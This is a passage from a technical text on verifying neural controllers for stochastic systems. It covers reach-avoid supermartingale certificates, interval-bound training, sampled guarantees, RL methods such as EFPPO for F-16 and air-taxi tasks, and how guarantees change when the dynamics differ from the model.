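| 1 to 2 | −0.071 | 0.101 | 0.03 |
| 1 to 1.5 | −0.071 | 0.044 | −0.03 |
| 1.5 to 2 | −0.271 | 0.095 | −0.18 |

GV is below −0.05 on the whole cell, but its computed upper bound is positive, so the check fails. After the cell is split in two, both halves pass. Neustroev and colleagues' verifier also halves each failed cell along every dimension and checks the smaller cells, up to a fixed number of times.

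### Three tasks for reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić and colleagues tested their procedure on three tasks, each with two state variables and a time limit of three hours. The tasks were the balancing pendulum, a linear system with limited control, and an agent that has to reach the centre of a square between two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. The table gives the highest reach-avoid probability they could certify for each task.

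| Task | RASM | Ranking supermartingale | RASM, briefly pre-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | failed |
| Obstacles | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

For the last column, they cut pre-training from 100 rounds of PPO to 20. When they kept the resulting policy fixed, they found no valid certificate for any task. When the learner could also change the policy, it succeeded on two of the three tasks and failed on the pendulum. Training the policy and certificate together can therefore repair a poor policy, but the pendulum result suggests that joint training needs a reasonable starting point. On the linear system, the policy pre-trained for 20 rounds ended with a higher certified probability than the one pre-trained for 100, so differences of a few percentage points may not mean much.

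Rescaling a finished certificate can raise its probability slightly. Suppose V is at most 0.95 on the initial set, at least 10 on the unsafe set and at least 0.2 everywhere. Subtracting 0.2 from V lowers the first two bounds to 0.75 and 9.8, which certifies 92.3% instead of 90%. If V is higher than 10 on the whole unsafe set, an engineer can use that higher level instead of 10, but only if the verifier has checked the decrease condition up to it.

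### Two tests of the RAS certificate

Neustroev and colleagues kept the policies fixed and trained only the certificates. Their first system is the swing-up pendulum described at the start. The second is a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise on each coordinate is 20% of that coordinate's value. It starts near (50, −50) and must reach a square of half-width 25 around the origin while avoiding the strip where the first coordinate is −80 or lower.

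Both specifications require ε = δ = 0.9. Training targets a V 40 times as high on the unsafe set as on the initial set. A factor of 10 would be enough, but the larger one leaves room for loose bounds. The verifier runs after every 1,000 training steps. The table gives averages over five random seeds, run on a laptop, with standard deviations in brackets.

| System | Initial cells | Time per verification | Verifications needed |
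|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 160,000 | 14.9 s (6.4) | 3.2 (0.8) |
| Brownian motion | 40,000 | 21.1 s (14.4) | 11.2 (4.0) |

Verification took about a minute in total for the pendulum and four minutes for the Brownian motion. The certificates support the reach-avoid half of the specification, subject to the details of the check described below. But the pendulum's noise never fades, so its δ is not a probability of staying forever.

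The check as printed has two gaps. It tests for expected decrease only in cells that lie entirely between the two relevant levels of V, so it skips cells that straddle a level. It also confirms that V is high on the boundary of the target, but not everywhere outside it. If V had a second low region outside the target, a policy that brought the pendulum to rest there could pass. Checking the straddling cells and requiring V to be high in all cells outside the target would close both gaps.

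Mistakes in the loss are less serious than mistakes in the verifier, which can let a false certificate through. One term in the printed loss penalises low values of V inside the target, where the certificate needs them. This is probably a misprint, but even if it isn't, it would only make training harder.

For the Brownian motion, an engineer can prove something similar by hand, assuming again that the control pushes towards the origin. Let r be the distance from the origin. Then

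G(rˢ) ≤ s·(0.02·(s − 1) − 1.5)·rˢ

which is negative for powers s up to 75. The initial set reaches out to r = 77.8, and the hazard begins at r = 80. With s = 75, the maximal inequality gives a probability of at least 1 − (77.8/80)⁷⁵, or about 88%, that the system never touches the hazard. Since r⁷⁵ never rises on average anywhere, the system also eventually stays in the target with the same joint probability. From any point within 24 of the origin, it stays in the target from then on with probability at least 95%. The neural certificate proves a slightly higher reach-avoid probability, but the function found by hand also gives a valid stay guarantee.

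### Training on the bounds

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verifier. Its loss uses interval bounds to measure the worst possible violation in each cell, rather than violations at sampled states. If this loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and the certificate is valid. If a network satisfies all the conditions with a margin, a fine enough grid brings its loss to zero, although training may not find such a network.

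The method limits the number of cells by splitting only those with the largest violations and merging neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions comfortably. Kong and colleagues compared it with Neustroev and colleagues' method after removing the latter's stay conditions. The policies were fixed and the required reach-avoid probability was 0.95.

| System | State variables | Separate verifier | Training on bounds |
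|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s, 49,306 cells | 423 s, 9,227 cells |
| Brownian motion | 2 | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
| Brownian motion | 3 | out of memory | 11 minutes, 7,319 cells |
| Brownian motion | 4 | not run | 71 minutes, 61,228 cells |
| Brownian motion | 5 | not run | 32 hours, 342,208 cells |

In five dimensions, the method used about as many cells as a uniform grid with 13 divisions per dimension. A grid with 200 divisions per dimension, as in the two-dimensional test of Neustroev and colleagues, would have 320 billion cells. Even so, the running time rose from seconds in two dimensions to more than a day in five.

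The method can also train the policy, because the policy affects the loss through GV. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems, again with a required probability of 0.95:

- the pendulum, in 5 minutes
- a two-dimensional Brownian motion whose goal does not contain the origin, in 6 minutes
- the Lorenz system, a three-dimensional model known for its chaotic behaviour, in 4 hours
- a three-dimensional model of the XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which has to pass from near-hover to forward flight, in 23 hours.

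The controllers were small, and the one for the Lorenz system was a linear function of the state. Every simulated run with the trained controllers succeeded.

These guarantees cover only reaching and avoiding. No policy could keep any of the four systems in its goal forever, because the noise acts throughout each goal. Adding a stay condition would therefore require different test problems as well as a different loss.

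### Random samples in ten dimensions

For systems with more variables, Kong and colleagues again use sampled states, but with a statistical guarantee. They train the certificate as usual, then freeze every layer except the last. The conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear programme can find the weights that give the highest reach-avoid probability while satisfying the conditions at N random states.

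Let k be the number of adjustable weights. If

N ≥ 2·(ln(1/c) + k) / η

then with confidence 1 − c, the probability that a new random state violates the conditions is at most η. With 17 weights, c = 10⁻⁹ and η = 0.001, about 75,000 samples are enough. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula.

For a ten-dimensional Brownian motion, a million samples took 94 seconds and gave η = 0.00013. The certificate would prove a reach-avoid probability of 0.999994 if its conditions held everywhere, but the guarantee allows them to fail in a region of small volume. In ten dimensions, a cube with sides 40% as long as those of the state space takes up only about 0.01% of its volume. The goal in this example is a cube with sides 25% as long as those of the state space, so the conditions could fail throughout a region much larger than the goal, and the system might get stuck there. Without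 further information, the sampled certificate implies no positive lower bound on the probability of success.

### Reinforcement learning without a proof

Reinforcement learning can handle still larger systems, but the evidence that its policies work comes from simulated runs.

So and Fan train policies to stabilise a system without random noise at a goal while avoiding hazards. Each policy minimises a cost that accumulates while the system is outside the goal, under the constraint that the system never enters a hazard. A common way to enforce such a constraint is to penalise violations and keep raising the penalty while they continue. If the system cannot avoid a hazard from some states, the penalty grows without limit and training becomes unstable.

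So and Fan instead give the policy a cost budget z. The policy minimises the larger of two numbers: the total cost minus z, and the highest value along the run of a function h that is positive only in the hazard. Suppose a direct route has a cost of 5 and reaches h = 1, while a detour has a cost of 8 and keeps h at −0.5 or below. With a budget of 5, the larger number is 1 for the direct route and 3 for the detour, so the policy takes the direct route. With a budget of 8, it is still 1 for the direct route but falls to 0 for the detour, so the policy takes the detour. The smallest budget for which the minimum is at most zero is the cost of the lowest-cost safe route. Their algorithm, EFPPO, trains one policy for a range of budgets, then trains a second network to predict the right budget for each state.

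The hardest test uses a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables. The jet has to settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 feet without leaving a corridor 400 feet wide.

| Method | Stays safe | Settles in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, adjustable penalty | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| EFPPO | 82.3% | 84.3% |

A run counts as settled if the jet is in the goal for the last 50 steps. Because So and Fan report the safe and settled rates separately, the share of EFPPO runs that were both safe and settled could be anywhere from 66.6% to 82.3%. Some runs may have started in states from which no policy could avoid the hazard.

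Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, train controllers for the whole specification under bounded disturbances. They assume an opponent chooses the disturbances to make the policy fail, and they assign the disturbances no probabilities. Their method first looks for the largest part of the target in which some policy can keep the system forever, then trains a second policy to reach that part safely.

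One of their examples is a cart that can accelerate at up to 3 units in either direction, while the disturbance can push it at up to 2. The cart can therefore always brake at a rate of at least 1. At speed v, it needs v²/2 units to stop. If the target is 2 units wide, the cart can stop inside it only if it enters at speed 2 or less.

To find the core, Chenevert and colleagues use a function g that is positive at safe states in the target and negative elsewhere. A network learns the lowest value that γᵗ·g takes over a run, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If the system can stay forever, the terms stay positive but shrink towards zero, so the lowest value is 0. If it must eventually leave, the lowest value is negative. The discount makes late departures hard to detect. With γ = 0.99, leaving after 500 steps counts for only 0.7% as much as leaving at once, so a small error in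 the network's estimate can hide it.

The controller switches to the holding policy when the learned function indicates that the system is in the core. If the network is exact, the system never leaves the core after that, so the controller does not need an extra bit of memory.

The method was tested on an air taxi with 18 state variables, which flies among buildings and other aircraft, and on a tractor with 5, which has to keep pace with a combine harvester. Each system's test consisted of 1,000 runs starting from states the method had classified as feasible.

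| Result | Air taxi | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step policy reaches the target safely and stays | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Reach-avoid policy reaches the target safely | 98.9% | 100% |
| Reach-avoid policy also stays | 0% | 73.5% |

The air taxi's reach-avoid policy almost always arrived safely but always left the target again, because it arrived too fast to stop.

These success rates are not certified lower bounds, because a trained network chose the disturbances in the tests of the learned set, and a stronger opponent might find disturbances that defeat the policy more often. Chenevert and colleagues also report that the method correctly predicted success or failure for 95.8% of starting states for the air taxi and 99.4% for the tractor. They judged these predictions by whether their own policy succeeded, so a state where it failed counts as infeasible even if a different policy could have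 succeeded.

### When the model is wrong

A certificate proves its bound only for the dynamics and noise in the model. If the floor under a robot becomes slippery, the proof may no longer apply, even if the policy still works.

The method of *VeRecycle* applies when the discrete-time dynamics change in a known set of states, whatever the new dynamics there are. Let ρ be the certified probability and m the lowest value of the certificate on the changed states. If m is at least 1, the new guarantee is

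min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

This works because the proof never relies on expected decrease at states above the failure level. Lowering this level to m excludes all the changed states, so a run that enters them counts as a failure. The lowest value only has to be taken over changed states outside the target, because a RASM imposes no condition on the dynamics inside the target.

In the paper's example, a robot has to cross from one room of a warehouse to the next with a certified probability of 0.88, so the failure level is about 8.3. An obstacle then appears in a third room, where the certificate can be as low as about 3.3. The guarantee falls to 0.70, but no retraining is needed. The same certificate cannot give a better guarantee unless the engineer learns more about the change, because the robot might stop wherever the dynamics have changed, and the certificate could not decrease there. In experiments,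 *VeRecycle* needed about a thousandth of the computation that a complete new certification takes.

The same reasoning would apply to a stay certificate that satisfies Kushner's condition. If V is at least m on the changed states, and m is no higher than the original limit, then a system that starts at x stays in the target with probability at least 1 − V(x)/m. A change near the lowest point of V would leave no useful guarantee.

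When the dynamics are uncertain everywhere, engineers have to estimate them from data. Žikelić and colleagues describe a common approach that restricts the controller to regions that are safe with high probability, using Gaussian processes to give a range of plausible dynamics at each state. They also discuss methods that give a statistical guarantee for each action separately, and note that errors accumulate over long runs.

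A certificate can avoid this accumulation if its conditions hold for every model in the plausible range. Suppose x' = κx + w, where κ is unknown and w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. An engineer observes 25 transitions from x = 1, and the average next state is 0.95. A 99% confidence interval for κ runs from 0.90 to just above 1, so it includes values for which |x| does not fall on average, however far the system is from 0. With 400 transitions and the same average, the interval runs from 0.94 to 0.96. For every κ in this interval, |x| falls on average when it is large enough, so the engineer can use |x| to prove that the system returns to a region around 0. The 99% confidence in this proof is separate from any probability the certificate gives.

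According to Kong and colleagues, some data-driven certificates need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Others, including the ones from their own sampling method, avoid this growth but allow the certificate conditions to fail in a small part of the state space. Their method also needs the exact drift and noise at each sampled state, so it does not help when these are unknown.
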